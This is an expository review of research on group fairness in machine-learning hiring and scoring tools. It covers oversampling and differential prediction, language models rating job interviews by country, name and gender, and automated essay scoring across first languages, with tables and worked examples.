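The choice of oversampling method hardly mattered. Equalising group sizes as well as pass rates usually raised the ratios by about 0.01 more than equalising pass rates alone. Hickman and colleagues suggest that copying successful minority applicants had already enlarged the minority groups enough to hide any separate benefit of equal group sizes. The difference between real and synthetic copies was even smaller, with synthetic copies doing slightly better with the questionnaire and slightly worse with the transcripts.

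### What happened to accuracy by group

The experiment was mainly about selection rates, but the researchers also published each group's accuracy. The next table gives averages over all models of each type.

| Inputs | Ratio in training data | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Original | 58.4% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| Questionnaire | 1.0 | 57.0% | 55.1% | 56.0% |
| Questionnaire | 1.4 | 54.5% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
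| Transcripts | Original | 62.2% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| Transcripts | 1.0 | 62.5% | 62.8% | 63.6% |
| Transcripts | 1.4 | 60.8% | 61.2% | 62.0% |

With the questionnaire, heavy oversampling almost closed the accuracy gap between White and Black applicants, but only by making scores less accurate for both groups, and more so for White applicants. With the transcripts, neither minority group was scored less accurately before oversampling.

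The employer rejected 63% of Hispanic applicants, so predicting rejection for all of them would have been right 63% of the time, which makes the high figure for this group less impressive. The same strategy would have been right for only 54% of Black applicants. The transcript models therefore learned more about which Black applicants would pass than about which Hispanic applicants would, even though the models' percentages for the two groups were similar.

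A model that perfectly reproduced the employer's past decisions would also reproduce their adverse impact, so raising the ratios requires some loss of accuracy. The experiment had no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the employer would have hired worse people. Hickman and colleagues expect oversampling to have smaller effects on more accurate models, which commercial developers with data on tens of thousands of applicants may be able to build.

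### Why the difference survives oversampling

Copying the records of successful minority applicants changes how often the group passes in the training data but doesn't change the answers future applicants will give. In an invented example, 100 majority and 100 minority applicants either mention relevant experience or don't. The employer passes 80% of those who mention it and 30% of those who don't, regardless of group. The developers then copy the records of successful minority applicants until both groups pass equally often in the data.

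| | Majority | Minority, original | Minority, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention experience | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| Pass rate with experience | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Pass rate without | 30% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall pass rate | 60% | 45% | 60% |

A model whose only input is experience gives applicants with the same experience the same score, whichever group they belong to. In the combined data, 84% of people with experience pass, compared with 40% of people without it, so the model still ranks people with experience first, as it did before the copying.

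Suppose another 100 people from each group apply, with the original rates of experience, and the employer advances 100 of the 200. The 90 with experience all advance, and the other 10 places go at random to people without it. About 64 majority and 36 minority applicants advance, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.57, the same as it would be without oversampling.

The copying can have an effect if the model has other inputs. Suppose 80% of minority and 5% of majority applicants share a feature of speech that has nothing to do with experience or with the employer's decisions. In the original data, the feature is useless. After the copying, inexperienced people with the feature pass 44% of the time and those without it 34%, so the model learns to use it as a tie-breaker. Nearly all of the 10 spare places then go to minority applicants, and the ratio rises to 0.66.

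The improvement comes from a bonus the model gives for a proxy, and it is limited because experience still counts for more. When a model has many inputs, oversampling can also shift weight away from the inputs on which the groups differ most. Part of the difference will remain unless the model stops using those inputs or offsets them completely.

### Balancing for equal accuracy

In *Mitigating biases in multimodal personality assessment* (2020), Yan, Huang and Soleymani tested whether balancing the data would narrow the accuracy gap in models that score personality and hireability. They repeated real cases until the groups had equal numbers and equal average ratings. According to Hickman and colleagues, this slightly narrowed the differences in accuracy by both gender and race. It also became harder to infer people's group from their scores. Because the method equalised numbers and average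 ratings together, it is unclear which of the two helped.

The small gains fit what psychologists have traditionally found in hiring tests. In *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (2024), a systematic review of 328 articles, Hickman, Huynh and colleagues conclude that balancing should help most when the groups need different formulas to predict job performance. Older research rarely found that the slope relating test scores to job performance differed between groups, although newer work disputes this.

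Developers don't always know which group each applicant belongs to. Putra, Azizah and Mawalim (2024) tried adversarially reweighted learning, which doesn't need this information. A second model identifies the kinds of cases that the scoring model gets wrong and gives them more weight in training. On two video datasets, this reduced differences in accuracy between groups by up to 0.11, though typically by less.

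### Equal selection rates and differential prediction

The oversampling experiment is also one of three studies in a joint article, *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In another of the three, Zhang and colleagues prove that algorithms trained with a limit on adverse impact almost always create differential prediction, meaning the same score goes with different average job performance in different groups.

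Psychologists usually test for this by fitting the equation

performance = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG

where S is the model's score and G is 1 for minority applicants and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ or b₃ differs from zero, the score predicts differently for the two groups.

The proof starts with an employer who wants the best possible performance from the people selected. Without a limit on adverse impact, the employer should rank applicants by expected performance. With a limit, each minority applicant selected is worth an additional λ points, and a stricter limit means a larger λ. The model can't see who belongs to the minority, so the best it can do is to rank applicants by

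expected performance given x + λ × probability of belonging to the minority given x

where x stands for the applicant's inputs. This probability is higher on average for minority applicants, so they receive a larger bonus. At any given score, they will then tend to perform less well in the job than majority applicants.

This rule moves some minority applicants down the list. Suppose λ is 0.5. One applicant has an expected performance of 3.4 and, based on the inputs, a 10% chance of belonging to the minority, which gives a score of 3.45. Another has an expected performance of 3.2 and an 80% chance, which gives 3.60. The second applicant now ranks above the first, even if the first is in fact from the minority the rule is meant to help.

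Zhang and colleagues checked the argument in 4,320 simulation runs with five common hiring measures, including cognitive ability and a structured interview. They found statistically significant differential prediction in 90% of the runs. The typical effect was modest, since group membership explained only about 2.6% of the variation in performance beyond what the scores explained. In one set of simulations that required a ratio of at least 0.7, the model rejected more than a fifth of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected. The correlation between scores and performance fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Milder differential prediction also appeared in test results from a Fortune 500 company where the groups' average performance was almost the same.

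The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn any relation, and that the training data is plentiful and drawn from the same distribution as the applicants. A large proportional sample meets the second condition, so the problem doesn't come from a shortage of minority data. In the simulations, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 5,000 people made little difference. The exceptions are when an ordinary model already satisfies the limit on adverse impact, and when the inputs carry no information about group membership.

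A weighted sum can produce differential prediction even if each of its inputs is free of it. Zhang and colleagues, contrasting weighted sums with flexible models, say this never happens. Suppose minority applicants average half a point lower on job performance and on each of two inputs. Within each group, the inputs are unrelated, and performance rises by one point for each point on either. Each input alone correctly predicts a half-point difference in performance, but their sum predicts a full-point difference.

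### Whether the original scores were fair

The theorem doesn't cover oversampling directly, but the bonus for the speech feature in the earlier example works in the same way. A formula in the 2024 review applies to any method that shrinks the score gap. Measured in standard deviations, the amount by which the majority's prediction line overestimates the minority's performance is approximately

d_Y − r × d_X

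where d_Y is the majority's lead in performance, d_X is its lead in scores, and r is the correlation between scores and performance within the majority. If d_Y is 0.2, r is 0.4 and d_X is 0.5, the result is zero and the scores are unbiased. Shrinking the score gap to 0.2 without changing r would overestimate the minority's performance by 0.12.

If the original score gap was 0.8, however, the scores underestimated the minority's performance by 0.12, and shrinking the gap to 0.5 would remove the error. Oversampling could therefore correct a model trained on unfairly harsh decisions. An employer can tell which situation it is in only if it has a trustworthy measure of job performance.

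Hickman and colleagues recommend oversampling in their review because it requires no new data, works with any type of model and has little effect on accuracy. They suspect that most organisations will accept some differential prediction in return for less adverse impact, since no statute deals with differential prediction. But the benefit they measured was also small, so the small effect on accuracy is not a strong argument by itself. They cite evidence that adjusting the data and then the algorithm works better than either step alone.

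### Changing the inputs or the objective

Several researchers have changed what the model learns from applicants' answers without changing the mix of applicants. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), who all worked for HireVue, tested two such methods on real video interviews. They point out that if managers give men lower ratings, a phrase such as "my husband" may help the model predict ratings merely because it suggests that the speaker is a woman.

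One of their methods repeatedly removes inputs that widen group differences and make predictions worse. The other adds a penalty for group differences to the error that training minimises. Both reduced group differences without making predictions less accurate, and the penalty worked better. Because the penalty falls as the score gap narrows, it may also produce the differential prediction that Zhang and colleagues describe.

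Campion (2025) concludes in a review, *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, that efforts to reduce group differences, including those of Rottman's and Zhang's teams, have slightly lowered both adverse impact and the accuracy of job performance predictions. Hilliard (2025) adds, in a thesis on recruitment tools, that remedies from computer science can conflict with good practice in psychological testing and with equal opportunity law.

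Campion also describes a 2024 study in which researchers avoided the tradeoff by using machine learning to score applicants' accounts of their past experience, which captured additional information about their skills. The scores predicted job performance better and reduced adverse impact. This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumes a fixed set of inputs.

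## Language models as interview scorers

Employers can now score interviews without first collecting rated examples. They give a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, an interview transcript and a description of what to look for, and ask it for a rating. This method uses no sample of past applicants whose make-up could be checked, so there is no clear answer to whether the training data was proportional.

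### Reading a transcript against a rubric

HireVue's system uses a language model only to prepare answers for a regression trained on rated interviews. When an employer uses a general language model instead, the model scores the answers itself, based on patterns in its training text and the employer's instructions. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues compare such a model to a human evaluator who relies on an intuitive sense of how experience and answers relate to a job.

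In their own test, the researchers had the model score 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. For each one, they gave it a list of a teacher's responsibilities, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the recorded interview. They asked for a one-paragraph summary of strengths and weaknesses, then for ratings from 1 to 5 of professionalism, experience and fit, and finally for a hiring recommendation on the same scale. The prompt contained no examples of rated applicants.

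A group can still be scarce in the text from which the model first learned. In *Invisible Filters*, a 2025 conference paper on interviews in India and the UK, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues write that Western sources dominate this text, but they give no shares. The make-up of the text behind most commercial models is largely unknown. It is also unclear which share matters. It might be that of Indian English, of Indian job interviews, or of written opinions about how a good applicant talks. Developers also adjust their models after this initial training to produce more desirable outputs, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that the adjustment can leave biases that are hard to predict.

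An employer therefore can't use most of the remedies described so far. It can't add Indian applicants to the training data and see whether the gap shrinks, which is how Chen and colleagues separated a shortage of data from other causes. It can only change the instructions or the model and measure the results.

### One hundred interviews from each country

Rao and colleagues recruited 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. Each recorded answers to five questions for an unspecified professional job. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university. The others came from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They spoke English as their first language, and half were 30 or older.

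Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders such as "Person X". They then told GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as a recruiter, avoid guessing the applicant's background, and rate each transcript from 1 to 5 on statements about four qualities. Technical problems reduced the set to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

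| Quality | GPT-4o median, India | GPT-4o median, UK | UK scores higher, GPT-4o | UK scores higher, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 | 76% | 80% |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 | 77% | 80% |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 | 79% | 75% |

The last two columns show the chance that a randomly chosen UK transcript outscores a randomly chosen Indian one, calculated from the study's test statistics with ties counted as half. If the groups scored alike, this chance would be 50%.

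Rao and colleagues write that Indian transcripts scored lower on every dimension. That is true of GPT-4o, but Gemini's difference on self-promotion was not statistically significant. The other differences are large. If scores were normally distributed, 76% would correspond to a gap of about one standard deviation. An employer who advanced the top half of an equal mix of the two groups would then take about 69% of the UK applicants and 31% of the Indian ones, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.45.

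The researchers also put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts, making eight versions of each. The names suggested a man or a woman, a North or South Indian, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly by region or caste, and small differences by gender disappeared in a stricter test. All the names were Indian, so the experiment doesn't show whether a British name would have raised an Indian applicant's score.

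### What the wording explains

To test whether language explained the gap in scores, Rao and colleagues fitted a regression predicting scores from the applicant's country and five features of the transcript: vocabulary variety, sentence length, readability, and the frequency of hedging words ("maybe") and assertive ones ("clearly"). The features left much of the gap unexplained. With them held constant, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling.

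Rao and colleagues conclude that the models reward sophisticated words and penalise long sentences, which could hurt speakers of formal Indian English. The arithmetic supports only the part about words. Their measure of reading ease is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In the regression for hireability, each extra word per sentence lowers the score by 0.014, and each extra point of reading ease lowers it by 0.016. Sentence length has almost no effect overall, because an extra word per sentence also reduces reading ease, which raises the score by 0.016. The same cancellation occurs for the other three qualities. Scores do rise with word length, by about 0.14 points for each extra tenth of a syllable per word.

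The regression also omits answer length. People who talk for longer repeat more words, which lowers the measure of vocabulary variety. This may be why a more varied vocabulary went with lower scores for storytelling.

Hedging made no significant difference in these transcripts, but it did in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025). The study used pairs of interview answers with the same technical content, one hedged and one confident. Language models, including Llama 70B, rated the hedged answers lower. Comparing two versions of the same answer isolates the effect of tone better than comparing different people's answers. The penalty would put a group at a disadvantage only if its members hedged more than others, which the experiment didn't measure.

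### From a score gap to an accuracy gap

Nobody rated the Indian and UK interviews, so the study has no ground truth. The UK applicants may have given better answers, since many were older and had probably worked for longer, or the models may have marked equally good Indian answers down, or both. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may be genuine, but still find it concerning because both groups were "randomly selected job seekers". However, one group came from a single university and the other from a research website, so neither was a random sample of its country's job seekers.

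Matching the applicants on age and experience would make the score gap easier to interpret, but it would provide little evidence about accuracy within each group. To measure that, the researchers would need trained people to rate every transcript without seeing the model's scores. With several raters for each transcript, they could check whether the ratings were equally reliable for both groups. They could then compare the model's scores with the ratings, as Hickman and colleagues did in their study of speech recognition, using both the correlation within each group and the gap between the groups' averages.

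Such a study would also need more people. With 99 and 95 transcripts and an overall correlation of 0.5, the accuracy gap would have to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 880 applicants from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10.

The raters should come from both countries, because raters may share the preference under investigation. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared parallel emails by native speakers and learners of Japanese. Japanese raters scored the learners lower on fluency, and also on status (how competent a writer seems) and solidarity (how likeable a writer seems). Six language models showed the same differences, but less strongly. Using such ratings as ground truth would hide the models' bias. Unlike the raters, the models also scored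 learners differently depending on their first language.

### Interview scores and later jobs

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial interview-scoring tool with professional recruiters by using applicants' later employment, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the interview. The tool uses RoBERTa and a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 rated interviews, not a general language model. But the study's design is a useful template for testing language models because it compares groups and follows applicants for a year.

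The tool and four recruiters scored 1,019 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. The tool's scores correlated with the recruiters' at 0.43, while the recruiters' scores correlated with each other at 0.66. The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men, whereas the recruiters scored them 0.11 below. The tool scored Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants 0.19 above White and Asian applicants, whereas the recruiters scored them 0.14 below. These scores may differ because the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool used only the transcripts.

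About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The next table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for an applicant who had scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Applicants | Tool's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | about 800 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Found work, if unemployed before | about 300 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | about 600 | 6.1 | −1.2 |

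When Avery and colleagues included both scores in one analysis, the tool's advantage over the recruiters was significant at the 5% level only for seniority. They had not planned to analyze that outcome, and some of these applicants may already have been senior. The tool's scores explained just 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14.

The researchers found no difference by gender or ethnicity in how well the scores predicted these outcomes. This is the most direct evidence here against an accuracy gap, but the study could only have detected a large one. Judging by the margin of error for the whole sample, a difference between men and women in the tool's 7.2 points would have had to be about 7 points to be statistically significant. The researchers could have missed atrue split of 10 points for one gender and 4 for the other.

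An equally strong relation between score and finding a job also doesn't mean that people with the same score have the same chance of a job in both groups. Finding a job is an imperfect measure of how well someone would do it, because it depends on other employers' decisions. If those employers discriminate, the outcome has label bias too.

### Changing the name and keeping the answer

Gaebler and colleagues didn't need ground truth because they changed only the applicant's apparent race and gender. They made eight versions of each teaching application, with names and pronouns that suggested a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, generally rated women moderately higher than men and minority applicants moderately higher than White applicants. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions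 or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

This method tests whether a name changes the score, not whether the score is accurate. If a model gives inaccurate scores to answers in a dialect common among Black applicants, it will do so under every name, and the experiment will show no difference.

Removing the names wouldn't prevent the models from inferring group membership either. In *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, researchers removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from the applications, then trained a simple model to predict race and gender from what was left. It was about as accurate as with the full applications, even when it used only the interview transcripts. The applicant's country may likewise have been easy to infer from Rao and colleagues' transcripts, despite the placeholders.

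Results for one model or task may not apply to another. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models on résumés with men's and women's names. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, although GPT-3.5 had favoured women in the teaching applications. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gap.

### Tests of newer models

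GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now old models, and newer ones can agree closely with human judgments of interviews. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared models with people on 100 excerpts from research interviews, using 2,400 human judgments. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.74 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.68. These averages cover all the excerpts together, so they don't show whether agreement differed between groups of speakers, and none of the excerpts came from job interviews.

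Studies of job interviews have often been too small to compare groups. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate personality from interviews that 130 students and 88 working adults typed to a chatbot. Its scores performed about as well as human ratings. But 78% of the students were women, so with an overall correlation of 0.5, the correlations for women and for the other students would have to differ by about 0.32 for the gap to be statistically significant. Language testing has the same problem. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of language models that score second-language learners, found nine studies that compared subgroups, with a median of 34 people in each. None directly examined whether a group was poorly represented in the model's training data.

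Newer models can also give the same answer different ratings. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini families on ten sample answers from a popular guide to job interviews. On a five-point scale, 77% of the ratings were "Leaning Hire". GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them "Leaning Hire" every time.

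The reliability of repeated ratings was 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro, 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4-mini's figure is low partly because its ratings varied little from one answer to the next. Scores with such low reliability would do little to distinguish applicants within any group. An accuracy gap measured for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so an employer would have to repeat the comparison with human ratings whenever the model changed.

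## Automated essay scoring

Studies of essay scoring can use far larger datasets than studies of interviews. One public collection contains 1,100 graded essays from speakers of each of 11 languages, enough to show differences too small to detect in a few hundred interviews.

Developers train essay scorers on human grades, much as they train interview scorers on human ratings. Older systems calculate a small set of features, such as grammatical accuracy and range of vocabulary, and combine them in a weighted sum. One of these is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and GRE exams. Newer systems are neural networks that take in the text itself. Developers usually fine-tune a network, which means they take one already trained on general text and train it further on graded essays.

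### Measuring agreement with human graders

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got grade i from people and grade j from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine assigned the same grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

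*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) compared a language model's grades with ETS's for 12,100 TOEFL essays on a three-band scale.

| Human grade | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 |

The 2,685 disagreements by one band count once each, and the two disagreements by two bands count four times each, for a total of 2,693. Random grading would give about 9,048, so kappa is 1 − 2,693/9,048, or 0.70.

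Kappa depends on how varied a group's grades are. The model agreed with the human grade for 76.5% of essays by German speakers and 76.1% of those by Arabic speakers, but kappa was 0.53 for German speakers and 0.69 for Arabic speakers. Few German speakers got a low grade, so the model would have matched their human grades fairly often by chance.

Kappa also doesn't show which way the machine errs. For that, researchers use the standardised mean difference:

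(machine mean − human mean) / √[(s²ₘ + s²ₕ)/2]

where sₘ and sₕ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Zhang, Johnson and Ruan (2024), in *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach*, cite 0.7 as a minimum for kappa and 0.15 as a limit for this difference in either direction. On one of their questions, people gave an average of 0.82 and the model 0.93, both with a standard deviation of 0.79, so the difference was 0.14. An overall figure near zero can still hide a machine that is too generous to one group and too harsh to another.

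### e-rater and essays from mainland China

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater with human graders by gender, ethnicity and country. A 2014 chapter by the same researchers, with the same title, reports that e-rater and people gave almost identical average scores to most groups. The notable exception was essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored much higher than people did. Essays from other Asian countries showed no such difference. Neither did essays from Taiwan, so the Chinese language is an unlikely explanation.

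ETS has suggested that coaching schools may be responsible, as many in mainland China have students memorise long stretches of text (reproduced in TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes*). Human graders may mark an essay down if they recognise this text as slightly off topic, whereas e-rater rewards its correct grammar and clear structure. Memorised paragraphs also make an essay longer, which may add to the difference. People tend to give longer essays higher grades, so an automated scorer can learn to reward length.

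Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human graders seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. Suppose an essay deserves 6 for grammar, 6 for organisation and 2 for relevance. An equally weighted average gives it 4.7, but a grader who never gives an off-topic essay more than 3 will give it 3. The two methods can agree on most essays and still differ widely for a group in which many people have memorised their answers. Adding more essays from that group to the training data won't solve the problem if none of the features measures relevance.

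ETS limited the harm by using e-rater only to check the human score on the GRE. When the two scores differ widely, another person reads the essay. Averaging a human score of 3 with an e-rater score of 5 would instead raise the essay's score to 4.

### Changing the mix of essays for e-rater

Mo Zhang, an ETS researcher, tested how the choice of training essays affects e-rater's scores on the GRE. *Sampling Issues and Error Control in Calibrating Automated Scoring Models for Essays* (Zhang, 2012) compared several sampling methods at five sample sizes. Samples that matched each country's share of test takers were among the most effective for scoring overall, but samples with equal numbers from each language group worked best for making scores comparable across groups. *The Impact of Sampling Approach on Population Invariance in Automated Scoring* (Zhang, 2013) reports that this result held whether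 scores were evaluated by agreement with human graders or by correlation with other measures of the test takers.

A single weighted sum fitted to groups with different slopes would produce this tradeoff, as in the earlier example of a 90/10 sample. Zhang's dissertation lists linear modelling as one possible cause of uneven scores, along with uneven human grading across groups and large differences in writing ability. Zhang prefers proportional sampling by country when both aims are considered together.

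### Balanced samples for neural scorers

Zhang, Johnson and Ruan repeated the comparison with BERT, a neural network with about 110 million parameters. They used 13 questions from a state science test. Students answered each question in about 20 to 40 words, and people graded the answers from 0 to 2. One training sample was random, and another had equal numbers of answers from four racial and ethnic groups. The next table shows the approximate number of answers from each group.

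| Group | Random sample of 1,000 | Balanced sample of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 500 | 140 |
| White | 250 | 140 |
| All others | 150 | 140 |
| Asian | 100 | 140 |

Balancing neither improved nor worsened fairness overall. On one question, every model scored Asian students too low on average, though one of two balanced versions reduced the error. This is a weak test of adding minority data, because the balanced sample had only about 40 more answers from Asian students. It is a better test of removing data, because balancing removed about 360 answers from Hispanic students with no clear harm to their scores. The researchers checked each group's average scores but not its kappa, so they could have missed changes in how well the models agreed with human graders.

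Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, changed the makeup of the training data more drastically. They trained BERT on short answers to 21 questions from the California Science Test, where about 15% of students are still learning English. Each training set was the same size and contained answers from only English learners, only other students, both groups in their real-world proportions, or equal numbers of both. The next table shows median results for the questions with the most and the least data. The score gap is the other students' average score minus the English learners', on a scale from 0 to 2.

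| Training data | Accuracy, about 30,000 learners | Score gap | Accuracy, about 200 learners | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades | – | 0.54 | – | 0.49 |
| Real-world mix | 93.1% | 0.54 | 76.1% | 0.47 |
| Equal numbers | 92.9% | 0.54 | 76.4% | 0.37 |
| Learners only | 92.0% | 0.52 | 53.9% | 0.14 |
| Other students only | 93.0% | 0.55 | 74.3% | 0.43 |

With plenty of data, even a model trained on no learners' answers reproduced the gap in human scores to within about 0.01 points. With little data, balancing the training data narrowed the gap well below the one in human scores without improving accuracy. A narrower gap helps learners only if the human graders were too harsh on them. The model trained only on learners did worst, perhaps because so few of them get high grades. On at least one question, that model's gap was exactly zero, as it would be if the model gave everybody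 the same score.

The accuracy figures cover all students together, so they are little help in measuring the accuracy gap between groups. Guo and colleagues also report no significant distortion of score gaps at an intermediate size of about 1,000 learners, but that group had only five questions. The test they used can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five questions, so no result could have been significant.

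These neural scorers were less sensitive to the training mix than e-rater, but the tasks also differed. GRE essays can vary much more in style than two-sentence science answers.

### Learners who answer well

A group can have a fair share of the data and still have almost no examples of good work. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied learners who got the top grade on the same California test. Their answers made up a median of only 3.76% of learners' answers to a question. The researchers drew random training samples of about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. A sample would have about 200 answers from learners, and at the median rate, eight of those would have the top grade.

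Human graders were already more likely to give the top grade to other students than to learners. The models widened that difference by an average of 1.2 percentage points, although the samples were close to proportional. The researchers then added 20 top-graded learner answers to the training data in four ways. In the fourth, GPT-4o rewrote other students' good answers in the style of learners. The averages below cover all five questions.

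| Added answers | Extra gap in top grades, percentage points | Extra gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.014 |
| Real | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| Repeated | 1.2 | 0.014 |
| Paraphrased | 1.3 | 0.017 |
| Content from other students, learner style | 0.7 | 0.005 |

Repeating or paraphrasing the few existing answers didn't help, as expected if the model needed new information. The other two methods did help, but the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Overall accuracy barely changed.

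Wang and Wu's team attribute the extra gap to scarcity. It could also arise because the text reveals who is a learner. Given a random pair of answers with the same grade, one from a learner and one from another student, a simple model could identify the learner's answer about 80% of the time. A scorer unsure whether an answer deserves 1 or 2 may then choose 1 for a learner because learners get 2 less often, and more data wouldn't prevent this. Scarcity is the better explanation here because the gap in machine scores almost exactly matches the gap in human scores in Guo and colleagues' largest datasets.

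### A language model and eleven first languages

Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google with 27 billion parameters, on 480 essays about two topics and tested it on 12,100 essays about eight other topics. The last column below shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the model's scores for each language and its average for essays that human raters put in the same band.

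| First language | Essays used in fine-tuning | Agreement, all essays | Agreement, high essays | Score offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26 | 76.5% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 23 | 75.9% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 13 | 78.4% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 52 | 77.5% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 9 | 79.8% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 5 | 75.6% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 7 | 79.1% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
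| Chinese | 83 | 78.5% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 30 | 76.1% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 50 | 79.1% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 56 | 79.2% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

Overall agreement hardly differed by language. With 1,100 essays in each group, chance alone would produce a spread of about 4 percentage points, which is roughly what Gayed found. A chi-square test on the 11 rates gives a p-value of 0.14.

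Among essays that human graders rated high, the model put 48% of those by Japanese speakers in a lower band, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. It made the opposite error with medium essays, moving many by German speakers up, so the overall rates were nearly equal. A university that accepted only applicants whom the model scored high would therefore turn away a much larger share of qualified Japanese speakers than of qualified German speakers.

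The fine-tuning data doesn't explain the pattern. Chinese speakers supplied the most essays but scored below the average for their band, while Korean and Spanish speakers supplied similar numbers but had offsets from that average in opposite directions. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of essays and the offset was −0.43, which is not significant. Gayed didn't retrain the model with a different mix of essays, and the test doesn't cover the far larger body of text used to pretrain Gemma.

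Part of the offset may reflect a real difference in writing quality. The public data gives only score bands, and European writers in the medium band may be nearer the top of it. Human grading errors add to this effect, because a low grade is more likely to be too low when the writer comes from a stronger group. The next table estimates both effects, assuming that each region's human scores are normally distributed and have a reliability of 0.8. The gap is the average for speakers of the four European languages minus the average for Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, on a five-point scale.

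| Human band | Gap in model's scores | Expected from wide bands | Expected from wide bands and grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality could explain nearly all of the gap in the high band but only about half of it in the other bands. ETS's original scores or a second round of grading would make this estimate more reliable.

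Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu that found a similar result for German speakers with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The model scored all four language groups tested higher than human raters did, and German speakers by the most, at 0.29 standard deviations. But the direction of an error can depend on the scoring system, since e-rater scored writers from mainland China too high, while Gemma gave Chinese speakers relatively low scores.

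Essays also contain clues to race. In an ETS experiment described by The Hechinger Report, Zhang and Johnson gave GPT-4o 13,121 argumentative essays by US students that experts had already graded from 1 to 6. According to Zhang, Johnson and Ruan, GPT-4o predicted the writers' race or ethnicity better than it predicted the essays' grades. An automated scorer could use such clues as proxies for race, but the ability to detect them doesn't prove that it does.

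### Doubts about the human grades

Gayed read the two essays that the model placed two bands above the human grade. Both were by French speakers and seemed competent, but their text broke off mid-sentence. One was 442 words, more than twice the median for low-graded essays by French speakers. The graders may have seen different text or penalised the essays for being unfinished, so it isn't clear that the model was wrong.

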